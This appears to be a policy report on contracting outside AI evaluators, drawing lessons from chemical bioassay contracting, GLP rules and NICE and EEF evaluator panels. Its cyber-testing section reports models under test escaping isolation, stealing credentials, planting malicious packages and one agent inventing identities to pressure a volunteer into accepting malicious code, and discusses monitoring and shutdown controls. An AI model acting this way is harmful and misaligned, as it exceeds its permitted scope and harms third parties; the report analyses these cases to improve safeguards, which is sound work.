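For the framework that AISI proposed in January 2025, DSIT wanted bidders to show that they complied with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protection against common internet attacks. Suppliers would hold material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. OFFICIAL is the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, and the SENSITIVE marking restricts the material to people who need it. DSIT planned to publish the detailed security requirements with the tender.

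Cyber Essentials costs a small firm only a few hundred pounds. The detailed requirements could cost far more, and most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the contract. Suppose separate laptops, a locked room, staff checks and monitoring software cost £30,000 a year. That is about 3 per cent of a £950,000 contract and half of a £60,000 one. It is more than three times the £9,000 that an engineer might earn for a single task under AISI's bounty, and she has no other government contracts to spread the cost over.

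Nobody seems to have measured how many small suppliers these conditions deter. DSIT didn't divide the framework into lots, so a firm that only recruited survey participants would apparently have faced the same conditions as one that tested cyber weapons. A buyer could instead set conditions according to how sensitive the material is. The engineer doesn't need any secrets to build a mock airline website. For more sensitive work, the buyer could lend her a laptop or let her use computers at its offices.

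These conditions mainly protect the buyer's secrets from outsiders, but in the accidents of 2026 the attacks came from the model being tested.

### How models reached real companies

Irregular tests the cyber abilities of new models for their developers. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks set inside a fictional company's computers. The developers intended these tests to be sealed off from the internet, but Irregular's test environment was connected to it.

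| Developer | Public disclosure in 2026 | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations' systems, the first in April |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website that shared a fictional target's name |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a weakness in an outside company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems in May |

Anthropic has published the most detail about its accidents. Its most serious case also involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public software library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model used credentials from one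 of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. A third, experimental model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found these cases only because it searched for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate accident, in which its models had escaped from an isolated test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. By 24 July it had found the three cases, and on 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. It could initially reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

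OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google confirmed its case about seven weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue.

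### Conflicting accounts

Irregular's explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's very well. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular in August, traces the issue to a single test scenario, with a company name that its staff had failed to match to a real domain, while Anthropic describes three scenarios. Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented. Google confirmed its own case weeks after the piece came out.

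Earlier that month, Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several break-ins into one incident. He also complained, in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that the company gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs.

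Constantin regards the affair as a problem of supplier management more than of what the models can do. That is a fair reading of the open internet connection, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after realising its target was real, while the experimental model stopped. Anthropic at first considered the accidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed recklessness and motivated reasoning in the models. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A buyer should plan for operational failures and model misbehaviour to happen together.

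Doing the work in government wouldn't have prevented such accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of its own tests, run from 25 to 28 July. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

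AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, whereas Anthropic's first case went unnoticed for three months. However, AISI caught the incident through general network security, because nobody was watching the test itself. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work, after getting help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

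Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on hold after the accidents and had restarted them by 31 August. A government contractor waiting for one of those models would have had no claim against Anthropic, even with an urgent deadline.

### Before the run: proof of isolation

Either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet, but neither did. The contract should name who will do this check and require a dated record of the result. That person should not have built the environment, because the builder is likely to repeat their own mistake.

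Anthropic now asks outside testers with reduced-safeguard models to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model. The testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't solve its task tends to look for other routes. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules.

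Instructions to the model also need careful wording. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

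Fictional names that match real companies are an easier problem to fix. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".example", that nobody can register for a real website, so a tester who uses them can't hit a real company by coincidence. However, a clever model may recognise that it is in a test. Irregular plans instead to recheck its invented names before each run, which makes the test more realistic but depends on somebody doing the check properly every time.

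Safety checks take time, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver thousands of runs. The buyer should therefore reserve a day for the checks and not let the developer or the contractor use that day for more testing.

### During the run: monitoring and stopping

Irregular reported that the accidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That sounds reassuring, but at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 independent runs has a probability of

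*1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent*

of at least one accident. Reading a random 100 transcripts afterwards would find one only about 1 per cent of the time.

In practice, software has to watch every run live. Irregular argues that hacking tests are full of suspicious behaviour, so ordinary monitors raise too many alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 5,000 runs, it raises 50 false alarms, while the expected number of accidents is 0.5. Monitoring is much easier in a sealed environment, because any attempt to connect to something other than the model should trigger an alarm. Tests that need the internet are harder to monitor and should be the exception.

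Irregular argues that some tests need internet access, since real attackers use the internet and a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. AISI left its own test open for the same reason, but now requires staff to justify internet access each time. A buyer could often instead supply copies of the tools and websites an attacker would use, or permit access only to a short list of addresses. If neither is realistic enough, the contractor should have to show that it can detect and stop an agent that goes beyond the agreed targets.

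The monitor should end a suspicious run without waiting for a person. The contractor's engineer on duty, the buyer and the developer should each be able to stop the whole evaluation without the others' consent. Restarting should require all three to agree. The contractor must still get its fee for the time lost, because otherwise it has a reason to let a doubtful run continue. The Australian guidance recommends testing the emergency shutdown, since operators may otherwise find out during an accident that it doesn't work.

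Stopping a run also affects the score. If the contractor counts stopped runs as failures, the model that breaks the rules most often will look the least capable. The report should list these runs separately.

Paying an engineer £90 an hour to be on call for a 72-hour evaluation would cost £6,480. This is about 2 per cent of a £280,000 contract, but 72 per cent of a £9,000 bounty. It makes more sense for the fund to pay for monitoring centrally than to ask each small evaluator to arrange its own.

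### After an accident: reporting and records

Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days, including a weekend, of finding its cases. Others took far longer. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a security company's co-founder, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's.

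A contract could require the evaluator to tell the buyer and the developer within 24 hours of discovering an accident, and to warn the affected organisation as soon as it finds someone to contact there. A preliminary warning is enough at that stage, because the victim mainly needs to change its passwords. If the agent has copied personal data, British law may separately require a report to the data regulator within 72 hours. The buyer could publish a short account after 30 days, subject to the same limits as test results.

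A deadline that starts when an accident is discovered doesn't help if nobody discovers it. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anybody had collected the network logs from Irregular's tests and who was responsible for reading them. He had already asked in August and considered Anthropic's reply insufficient. A single line in a contract can assign responsibility for collecting and reading the logs.

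The evaluator should also record which version of the environment each run used. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that buyers be able to find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests. That would have been useful when Irregular's faulty environment reached at least four customers. The records also help buyers interpret scores, because an agent that spent hours attacking the wrong company wasn't attempting the task.

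### Who pays for the damage

A small firm that earns £60,000 for a cyber test can't pay for £2 million of damage to a hospital. The hospital never signed the contract, so a limit on liability between the buyer and the contractor doesn't limit what the hospital can claim from either of them. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the hospital may get very little unless somebody else is also liable.

Insurance is the usual way to cover accidents, but contractors may find it hard to buy. Insurers have little experience with these accidents, and a policy may exclude attacks carried out by the policyholder's own systems. The government buyer should read the exclusions before accepting a contractor's insurance certificate.

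Liability for an accident could depend on who controlled its cause. The contractor would pay, up to the limit of its insurance, if it skipped an agreed check or ignored an alarm. The developer would pay if it supplied the wrong version of the model or hid dangerous behaviour it already knew about. The government would cover the remaining damage, since it ordered the test for the public's benefit, although a department would normally need the Treasury's approval to promise this. The developer has to accept its share in the access agreement, because it doesn't sign the contract between the government and the contractor.

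Irregular's case shows how hard it would be to assign blame after an accident. Irregular built the environment, Anthropic told the models the environment was offline, and neither company was watching the runs live. Anthropic decided to make repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is good engineering practice but doesn't settle who is legally liable. According to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers have said whether any of the affected organisations is considering legal action.

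### What existing agreements contain

Anthropic's list for outside testers is the closest thing to a template contract. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, and a buyer could copy parts of them into a contract. The practices include connecting agents only to approved addresses, using each test machine only once, and giving outsiders a way to report an accident. The table also draws on The Vanguard USA's summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

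| Term | Anthropic's list | American practices |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of isolation | Before every evaluation | Test controls before use, and check them before a restart |
| Live monitoring | Yes, by software | Monitor for unexpected activity |
| Authority to stop | Monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Set shutdown rules in advance |
| Reporting | No published deadline | Follow the law, and otherwise report voluntarily |
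| Insurance and liability | Not on the list | Not among the ten practices |

OpenAI promised in August to review its rules on isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification. NIST announced CAISI's agreements with developers without describing any terms on accidents. British government contracts usually require insurance and limit each side's liability, but the standard terms weren't written for software that might attack a third party. No published agreement in this field seems to contain all the terms in the table.

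The main objection to adding these requirements is that only large companies could comply. A buyer can address much of this objection by running one well-protected test environment and inviting small evaluators to use it. The evaluators would write the tasks, and the buyer would handle isolation, monitoring and insurance. But a single mistake would then affect every evaluator, as Irregular's mistake affected four developers. The buyer should pay an outside team to try to break out of the environment, and give that team a different model from the ones under test.

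## Chemical safety testing: one contractor managing many laboratories

From 1974 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) paid one company, Tracor Jitco, to hire and supervise the laboratories that tested chemicals for cancer risk. Tracor Jitco inspected the laboratories and prepared the reports on their results, a much larger role than that of the UK's fund administrator, which processed applications and payments. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that NCI often didn't know what was going wrong in the laboratories.

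### How the tests worked

NCI published guidelines for the test, called a bioassay, in Sontag, Page and Saffiotti's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Bioassay in Small Rodents* (1976). In the standard version by the 1980s, laboratories gave a chemical at several doses to groups of 50 rats or mice for two years, starting at weaning. They ran shorter tests beforehand to find suitable doses and the organs most at risk. After the two years, technicians dissected the animals and prepared about 25,000 tissue slides, which a pathologist examined for tumours. The whole process took five or six years per chemical, according to GAO's *National Toxicology Program* (1985). In 1979 NCI put the cost of one bioassay at $200,000 to $225,000, but The Cancer Letter's *Obey Convinces House HEW Subcommittee to Cut $17 Million From Control* mentions other estimates closer to $500,000.

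Small mistakes can change the result of such a test. Suppose 5 of 50 dosed rats develop a rare tumour and none of the 50 undosed rats do. If the chemical had no effect, the probability that all five tumours would appear in the dosed group is

*(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 2.8 per cent*.

Most researchers would count that as evidence against the chemical. If the pathologist misses one of the five tumours, the probability rises to 5.9 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. A rat that loses its ear tag and ends up in the wrong group could have the same effect.

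The table shows who did each job while Tracor Jitco ran the programme and who did it after the National Toxicology Program (NTP) took over. The NTP is a joint effort of several federal health agencies.

| Job | Under Tracor Jitco | Under NTP in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing chemicals | NCI | Heads of federal health and regulatory agencies |
| Hiring laboratories | Tracor Jitco | NTP |
| Inspecting laboratories | Tracor Jitco | NTP staff and three audit firms |
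| Reading slides | The laboratory, with a second firm checking from 1978 | The same, with a panel to settle disagreements |
| Writing the report | Tracor Jitco, for NCI to publish | NTP, with outside scientists reviewing it in public |

NCI chose the chemicals itself and never left that choice to Tracor Jitco. It based its choice partly on how many people came into contact with each chemical, as Cameron (1978) explained in *Chemicals Being Tested for Carcinogenicity by the Carcinogenesis Testing Program*.

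### Why NCI hired a manager

Until 1974, NCI dealt with the laboratories directly. It stopped because it was short of staff, and the shortage continued. When GAO looked at the testing programme a few years later, 20 of its 49 posts were vacant, including 13 scientific ones. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Denies GAO Report That Backlog Still Exists* reprints GAO's explanation that scientists who supervised outside contracts weren't allowed to do their own research, and that industry paid veterinary pathologists much better than the government did.

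A buyer without the experts to supervise laboratories will also struggle to supervise a contractor hired to manage them, because it lacks the experts for that too, although hiring one seems a sensible response to the shortage.

Tracor Jitco won the first contract in a competition. It was worth about $6.6 million and was NCI's second biggest, according to The Cancer Letter's *Tracor Lands Second Biggest NCI Contract* (1974). After the first year, NCI expanded the contract several times without competition, to $41.3 million, and by 1979 it planned to pay another $65 million over four years. NCI argued that past and ongoing work were hard to separate and that it needed one contractor for everything. GAO's *National Cancer Institute's Management of a Prime Contract With Tracor-Jitco* (1979) objected more strongly to NCI's supervision of the company than to the lack of competition.

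NCI reimbursed Tracor Jitco's costs and paid it a fixed fee, plus an award fee that depended on how satisfied NCI was. Of the planned $65 million, about $3.3 million was for award fees. But NCI relied on Tracor Jitco to report the problems that would reduce this fee. A company in that position can leave out a problem without lying, for example by deciding that a broken humidity alarm is too minor to mention.

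### What GAO found

Tracor Jitco didn't report every deficiency it found in the laboratories or make sure the laboratories corrected them. It also missed some that could have affected the results, according to GAO (1981). NCI didn't notice, because it made too few checks of its own. GAO told NCI to visit the laboratories more often and to use what it saw when setting the award fee.

NCI also had a backlog of unreported bioassays. It didn't require full reports until 1976, and then had few people to work on them. GAO's *Operations of the National Cancer Institute's Carcinogenesis Programs* (1979) counted at least 223 backlog bioassays that NCI had not reported to Congress. At $200,000 each, they would have cost about $45 million. NCI replied that the backlog no longer existed and that most of the results had appeared as research papers. The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, accused GAO of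 ignoring this reply, but conceded two weeks later that NCI had written it after GAO's report came out.

Tracor Jitco wasn't to blame for all the problems. GAO thought NCI supervised the company's report-writing well. GAO's *Need To Improve Administration Of A Carcinogen Testing And Carcinogenesis Research Contract* also criticised NCI's lax supervision of research at the University of Nebraska's Eppley Institute, which worked for NCI directly. NCI had paid for low-priority projects there and knew little about what they had achieved. Its officials didn't know that the institute was breeding more animals than the research needed.

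### The handover to the National Toxicology Program

By September 1979, six months after GAO's main report, the testing programme was phasing out the contract with Tracor Jitco. NTP had inherited 147 chemicals in long-term tests, and Congress had added $23 million for more. In The Cancer Letter's *Rall Says NTP Must Have New Positions to Spend Extra $23 Million*, NTP's director, David Rall, said he needed 28 more staff to take over the company's work and spend the extra money.

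NTP started to take over supervision of the laboratories in May 1982 and did not finish until May 1983, about four years after GAO's report. A buyer that wants to be able to dismiss its administrator should therefore keep enough staff to do the job itself, at least for a while.

NTP's staff visited each laboratory every quarter, and once a year a larger team spent two or three days there. A new database rejected some impossible entries, such as a feeding record for a dead animal. At five laboratories that GAO examined closely, annual reviews each listed between 10 and 53 points to correct. Some were trivial, such as an out-of-date training file, but one laboratory had thrown away livers that NTP might have needed to re-examine. In late 1983, NTP barred 5 of its 16 other laboratories from new tests for poor work.

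The seventeenth laboratory, the Gulf South Research Institute, caused the most trouble. In 1983 NTP withdrew a draft report on methylene chloride, a common solvent, because Gulf South had mixed up animals and kept inaccurate records. A group representing solvent makers and users had an obvious interest in discrediting the study, but it had found similar errors and was right about the records. NTP ended Gulf South's contract that October, after years of poor slides, missed tumours and wrong diagnoses.

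NTP had signed that contract, worth about $2.4 million, only in September 1982, when it already knew about the laboratory's problems. Direct supervision didn't prevent this mistake, but it probably helped NTP act on it within 13 months.

Repeating Gulf South's studies could have cost between $2 million and $11 million. GAO thought the government was unlikely to recover its money from either Gulf South or Tracor Jitco, because the contracts paid them for hours of work and didn't require valid results. NTP's parent institute then began adding a clause that required laboratories to redo faulty work or pay for it. AISI's bounty, by contrast, paid builders only for accepted tasks. Few small evaluators could afford unlimited rework, so a redo clause in their contracts would need a cap.

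NTP also hired three audit firms, for about $739,000 each, to check its laboratories. It wanted them to look for problems while animal studies were under way, but after the Gulf South affair it first used them to check finished studies. By August 1984, NTP and the firms had audited 38 studies. They judged 2 of the 8 Gulf South studies compromised and hadn't decided about the other 6. They found none of the 30 studies from other laboratories compromised.

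GAO concluded that NTP was supervising its laboratories closely. This is good evidence that NTP made the visits and followed up on problems, but weaker evidence that the tests became more accurate. GAO's staff didn't judge the science in the audit reports, and nobody compared error rates before and after the handover.

Gulf South also complained that NTP had given part of its work to Experimental Pathology Laboratories, which checked Gulf South's slides. GAO found that the firm hadn't reviewed those studies. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't be able to win work by failing a competitor, and NTP later banned firms from combining the two roles.

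### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Gulf South's work was poor, but GAO didn't accuse it of fraud. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) committed fraud on a huge scale. It worked mainly for companies that needed safety data for their own products, which is a different market from NCI's programme. Rosner and Markowitz report in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* that IBT did about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35 to 40 per cent of those done in private American laboratories.

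The conditions at IBT alone would have ruined many of its studies. Schneider's *Faking It* describes a room that staff called the "Swamp", where an automatic watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist and left four inches of water on the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs, and rats died of exposure. In some studies, staff replaced sick animals with healthy ones, which makes a harmful chemical look safe.

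According to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered the fraud in 1976, when its inspectors found that IBT's raw data didn't match its reports. Monsanto was one of IBT's customers and has an interest in presenting itself as a victim. Courts later convicted employees of both companies, according to Rosner and Markowitz.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ordered an audit of the IBT studies that companies had used to register pesticides. ENSSER, an advocacy group of European scientists, says 15 per cent of American pesticides were in doubt. At a meeting about the affair, one EPA official argued against replacing all of IBT's data because many of the studies were satisfactory. But Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion piece based on the meeting's transcript, reports that EPA accepted there that over 80 per cent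 of IBT's results were invalid. That figure probably covers only the results EPA had looked at, not all 22,000 studies. In 1980 a Canadian official wrote that his department considered all of IBT's long-term rodent studies invalid.

No reliable total seems to exist for the cost of replacing the studies. At $200,000 to $500,000 each, a hundred new long-term studies would have cost $20 million to $50 million. Monsanto says it repeated all the studies for its weedkiller Roundup after the audit found some of them invalid. The delay may have mattered more than the money, since regulators spent years making decisions about products without sound data.

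### Good laboratory practice

The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice, or GLP, took effect in 1979. The NTP adopted them voluntarily in 1981, and the EPA issued its own versions for pesticides and industrial chemicals in 1983.

Every study must have a study director, a named scientist responsible for all of it, including the interpretation and the report. This prevents a laboratory from blaming a mistake on a gap between departments, but it doesn't guarantee that the director is competent.

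The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, whose staff can't work on the studies they check. The unit inspects each study while it is running, compares the final report with the raw data, and signs a statement listing the dates of its inspections. But its staff still work for the laboratory, which wants to please its customers. FDA inspectors can ask for the unit's procedures, but not normally for its list of faults, because the unit would write a less honest list if it expected the government to read it.

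Raw data include notebooks, instrument readings and slides. Staff must record data promptly and may not hide an original entry when they correct it. The laboratory then usually stores the material for two to five years, depending on what happens to the product. Government inspectors may visit and copy the records, and the FDA can ignore a study if the laboratory refuses to let them in.

If everyone follows the GLP rules, an outsider can reconstruct what the laboratory did. These rules would have made IBT's fraud much harder, but not impossible. Craven Laboratories, which measured pesticide residues, was at the centre of another fraud case in the 1990s. That case is only weak evidence against GLP, because EPA didn't extend its GLP rules to residue studies until 1989.

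The more serious criticism is that an honest, well-documented study can still be badly designed. In 2009 John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues made this argument about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that imitates the hormone oestrogen. Regulators had relied heavily on a few industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses, and had given less weight to the many academic studies that found harm. Myers and colleagues objected that GLP doesn't require a sensitive method or a suitable animal. One of the GLP studies had used a strain of rat they considered insensitive to oestrogen.

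Rochelle Tyl, who had led the criticised studies, replied that regulators judge design by separate test guidelines. She pointed out that such studies usually have more animals and more doses than academic experiments, and that regulators can inspect the raw data. This is a fair defence of GLP as a set of rules about conduct and records, but it doesn't justify trusting a study's design more merely because the study complied with GLP.

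NTP didn't rely on GLP alone either. It dropped Gulf South mainly because of bad pathology and doubts about the overall quality of its work. It also paid a second pathologist to reread a sample of slides from every study. When the two pathologists disagreed, a panel of four to six others looked at the slides.

### Applying this to a fund for AI evaluations

An AI fund can follow NCI in having the government choose what to test. It can also let an administrator advertise, sign agreements and pay evaluators without much danger. The danger starts when the buyer has too few reviewers and asks the administrator to judge the quality of the tests as well. If its bonus depends on the number of accepted tests, the administrator will have the same reason to overlook faults that Tracor Jitco had. GAO's remedy would work here too. The buyer would check some of the tests itself and base the bonus on what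 it finds.

These checks are much cheaper for AI. NCI couldn't repeat a two-year rat study to find out whether a laboratory had been careless, but the buyer of an AI evaluation can copy the test for free and rerun it on its own computers. The buyer still has to pay for computing and staff time, and needs access to the same model.

However, the ease of copying makes public review riskier. Publishing NTP's reports did not make chemicals harder to test, but a secret AI test loses its value once developers have seen it. A buyer that keeps its test secret therefore loses some of the help that NTP got from the solvent industry, which had a strong reason to look for mistakes. The buyer could regain some of that help by showing developers a few of the tasks, or all of them once it stops using the test.

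A fund that already has a second evaluator recheck some results could also use a panel like NTP's to settle disagreements between the two evaluators. The fund should not let the second evaluator take over the first one's contract.

Speed is a bigger difference. A chemical is the same after six years of testing, but an AI developer may replace or change its model within months. NTP's full process of inspection, second reading, audit and public review would be far too slow to repeat for every new model. The buyer should put that effort into checking the test itself, with acceptance tests before it pays, and check each run more briefly. It should also avoid starting more evaluations than it can report. NCI's old results on a solvent were still useful when they appeared, but a year-old result on a model that nobody uses any more would be much less useful.

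The main parts of GLP have fairly obvious counterparts in AI evaluation.

| GLP | For an AI evaluation | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Study director | One named person signs the method and the result | She may have chosen an easy test |
| Quality assurance unit | Someone outside the project checks the code, records and report | A two-person firm has nobody to spare |
| Raw data | Transcripts, code, settings and the exact model version | The developer may withdraw that version |
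| Inspection | The buyer can see all the records and rerun the test | The buyer may not recognise weak elicitation |

The fund could provide one quality unit for all its small evaluators, which would also make the unit independent of the people it checks.

Standard protocols are harder to copy. NTP's quality coordinator thought that a thorough review of one study showed how a laboratory would handle its others, because the same staff followed similar protocols in the same building. AI evaluations vary much more. A team that builds a good flight-booking test may build a poor hacking test, so the buyer has to check both. A common format such as Inspect makes the code easier to review, but it doesn't settle which tasks to include or how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. Until evaluators agree more on these choices, a GLP-style certificate for AI evaluations would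 mostly confirm that the records are in order.

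## Health and education: standing panels of independent evaluators

The US National Cancer Institute put one company in charge of its laboratories. British funders of health and education research instead deal directly with a pool of evaluators, mostly at universities and research institutes, and give each new job to one of them. Two American institutes show what can happen to such arrangements under pressure. One gets half its money from the industry it studies, and the other lost much of its research programme within a week.

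### The assessment groups behind NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. A company that wants NICE to recommend its drug submits its own trial results and an economic model, which estimates what the health service would pay for each extra year of healthy life. The company wants that figure to be low, so NICE has an outside group check the submission before a committee decides.

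Suppose a new drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the old one. If it adds half a year of healthy life, each extra year of healthy life costs £24,000. If the group thinks the trial supports a gain of only 0.3 of a year, the cost rises to £40,000, and the committee may turn the drug down.

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which spends the government's health research money, pays academic groups to do this work under contracts that last several years. According to NIHR's *Request for Information*, these "standing groups" can work quickly because nobody has to commission each project separately. Nine groups held contracts in the round that ended in 2022. The Southampton group's current contract runs from 2022 to 2027, according to the University of Southampton's *Production of Technology Assessment Reviews (TARs)*.

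Warwick Evidence's *Annual Report* for 2020–21 lists 25 core staff, including doctors, health economists, statisticians and specialists in searching the literature. Together they can handle most topics, though no single drug needs all of them. The University of York's *TAR projects* shows that its group's work in 2025 ranged from apps for insomnia to a treatment for brain tumours.

NIHR buys this work in units. In 2022–23 Warwick Evidence had a contract for 16 units a year, with a short report counting as one unit and a long report as 2.67. NIHR could order 16 short reports or six long ones without knowing in advance which drugs they would cover. The group delivered 82 per cent of its units that year, in line with expectations.

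The best public guide to prices comes from related schemes. According to National Health Executive, NIHR gives nine other groups, which review research for the wider health system, £2.5 million each over five years and thinks they could complete up to 45 projects a year between them. At that rate, a project would cost an average of £100,000.

NICE also has its own smaller pool of evaluators under a framework agreement. Two universities, a hospital trust and a Welsh health board shared the work from 2022 to 2025, with a ceiling of £5.88 million (NICE, *External Assessment Centres Framework*, 2022). One eleven-week job in the summer of 2023 cost £48,092 (NICE, 2023). The next framework runs for only 21 months, from July 2025 to March 2027 (NICE, 2024). Suppliers could bid separately to assess evidence or to give NICE technical advice, according to Find a Tender.

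### One drug, from assignment to guidance

NIHR allocated the assessment of brolucizumab, a drug for the eye disease wet age-related macular degeneration, to Warwick. Some groups also do commercial work for drug companies, so a group has to check for financial ties to the manufacturer or its rivals before it accepts each topic. The finished report lists its authors' interests.

A group normally has eight weeks to read the submission, question the company, rerun the economic model with its own assumptions and write a report. The company then checks the report for factual errors. In this case the company also sent comments on the group's assumptions, a new survey of experts, more scenarios and a new price for a competing drug, which it also made. Warwick had to assess all of this and redo its analyses.

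Then the pandemic interrupted the appraisal. In June 2020 Warwick reran its figures because the price of another competing drug had changed. In July it revised the report after a second round of corrections from the company, and in October it reran the figures because NICE wanted to use a different confidential price. The committee met on 10 November, and NICE recommended the drug in February 2021. NICE publishes the groups' reports with the committee's papers, after removing confidential prices and data.

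Warwick asked NIHR for an extra 0.3 units for this work. Over the year, it asked for 3.2 extra units across six pieces of work, equivalent to about three more short reports.

The main cause was late evidence. NICE had started to let companies submit new data after the group had finished its report, and the group then had 8 to 10 days to assess it. By then its staff had usually moved on to another drug. In the appraisal of one lymphoma treatment, the company made four submissions. Other requests from NICE arrived late in the working day, sometimes with less than 24 hours to answer. Warwick Evidence still met all the revised deadlines, in a year when many of its staff were also looking after children at home. This is one group's account of an unusual year, and the group had a reason to ask for better terms, but its count of extra units is specific enough to take seriously.

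Short reports also do little for an academic career. The University of Exeter says that longer assessments, for which a group often builds its own model, appear in the journal *Health Technology Assessment*. But NICE mostly wants short reports, so Warwick has to let its staff do other research if it wants to keep them.

The groups seem to affect decisions. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), published by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, compares the cost-effectiveness figures that committees used with those of the company and the group. The committee's figure was closer to the group's in 55 per cent of topics in 2023–24 and 70 per cent in 2024–25. The industry regards this as a problem, but it could equally mean that companies' submissions were too optimistic. The percentages can't show which side was right.

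Some suppliers stay for many years. The group at Newcastle Hospitals has worked for NICE for nearly 15 years and is on its fifth consecutive contract. Experience helps with this work, but NICE would find such a group hard to replace. NICE has at least widened its pool of suppliers beyond Britain. A Dutch group worked on six NICE projects in the months before November 2025, according to iMTA's *Our recent work for NICE* (2025).

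### How the Education Endowment Foundation appoints an evaluator

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, pays for programmes that might help poorer pupils catch up, such as tutoring or a new way to teach fractions. It then pays a separate organisation to find out whether they work. According to EEF, this evaluator comes from a panel of 25 organisations, including universities, the Institute for Fiscal Studies and the polling company Ipsos.

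EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) sets out the process. EEF chooses a programme to evaluate, then sends the panel a description of it and the criteria for scoring bids. Members who want the work send a short expression of interest. At least two of EEF's evaluation staff score these, ask the best candidates for a full proposal and a budget, and score those in the same way. If too few panel members have the right expertise, EEF can open the competition to everyone. EEF asks each member to express interest in at least one project a year, so that the panel doesn't fill up with members who never bid.

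The organisation that developed the programme has no vote in choosing the evaluator. It may hope to sell the programme to thousands of schools, and an evaluator that depended on the developer for its next job would have an incentive to report good results, as did the auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose for themselves.

However, the developer helps design the evaluation. It attends a workshop and two three-hour meetings with the evaluator and EEF, and all three make the key decisions together. The developer is needed because only it knows how the programme is supposed to work. But British academics' experience with government departments suggests that a client's influence over the questions matters more than its later comments on the report, so these meetings are the weakest point in the evaluator's independence.

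The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) has the evaluator write a protocol stating what it will measure and how, and publishes it online. If the design changes, the old version stays up. In a randomised trial, the evaluator also writes a detailed statistical plan about three months after schools are split into groups and before analysing the data. These plans stop the evaluator from quietly switching to whichever test the pupils did best on.

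Two outside reviewers read the final report and, if it estimates the programme's effect, rate the security of that estimate from zero to five padlocks. The rating measures how far readers can trust the estimate, so a programme that had no effect can still earn five padlocks. To get the top rating, a trial must normally have been able to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations and have lost no more than a tenth of its pupils.

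The developer sees the report after the reviewers do and can comment on it. EEF publishes the report whatever the result, pays the evaluator in stages as it completes agreed tasks, and requires the evaluator to deposit the data in an archive. EEF also reruns the main analysis, though usually after publication because it is short of staff. It says it has very rarely found possible errors. A buyer of AI evaluations should run this check before publication.

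### Why so many good trials were uninformative

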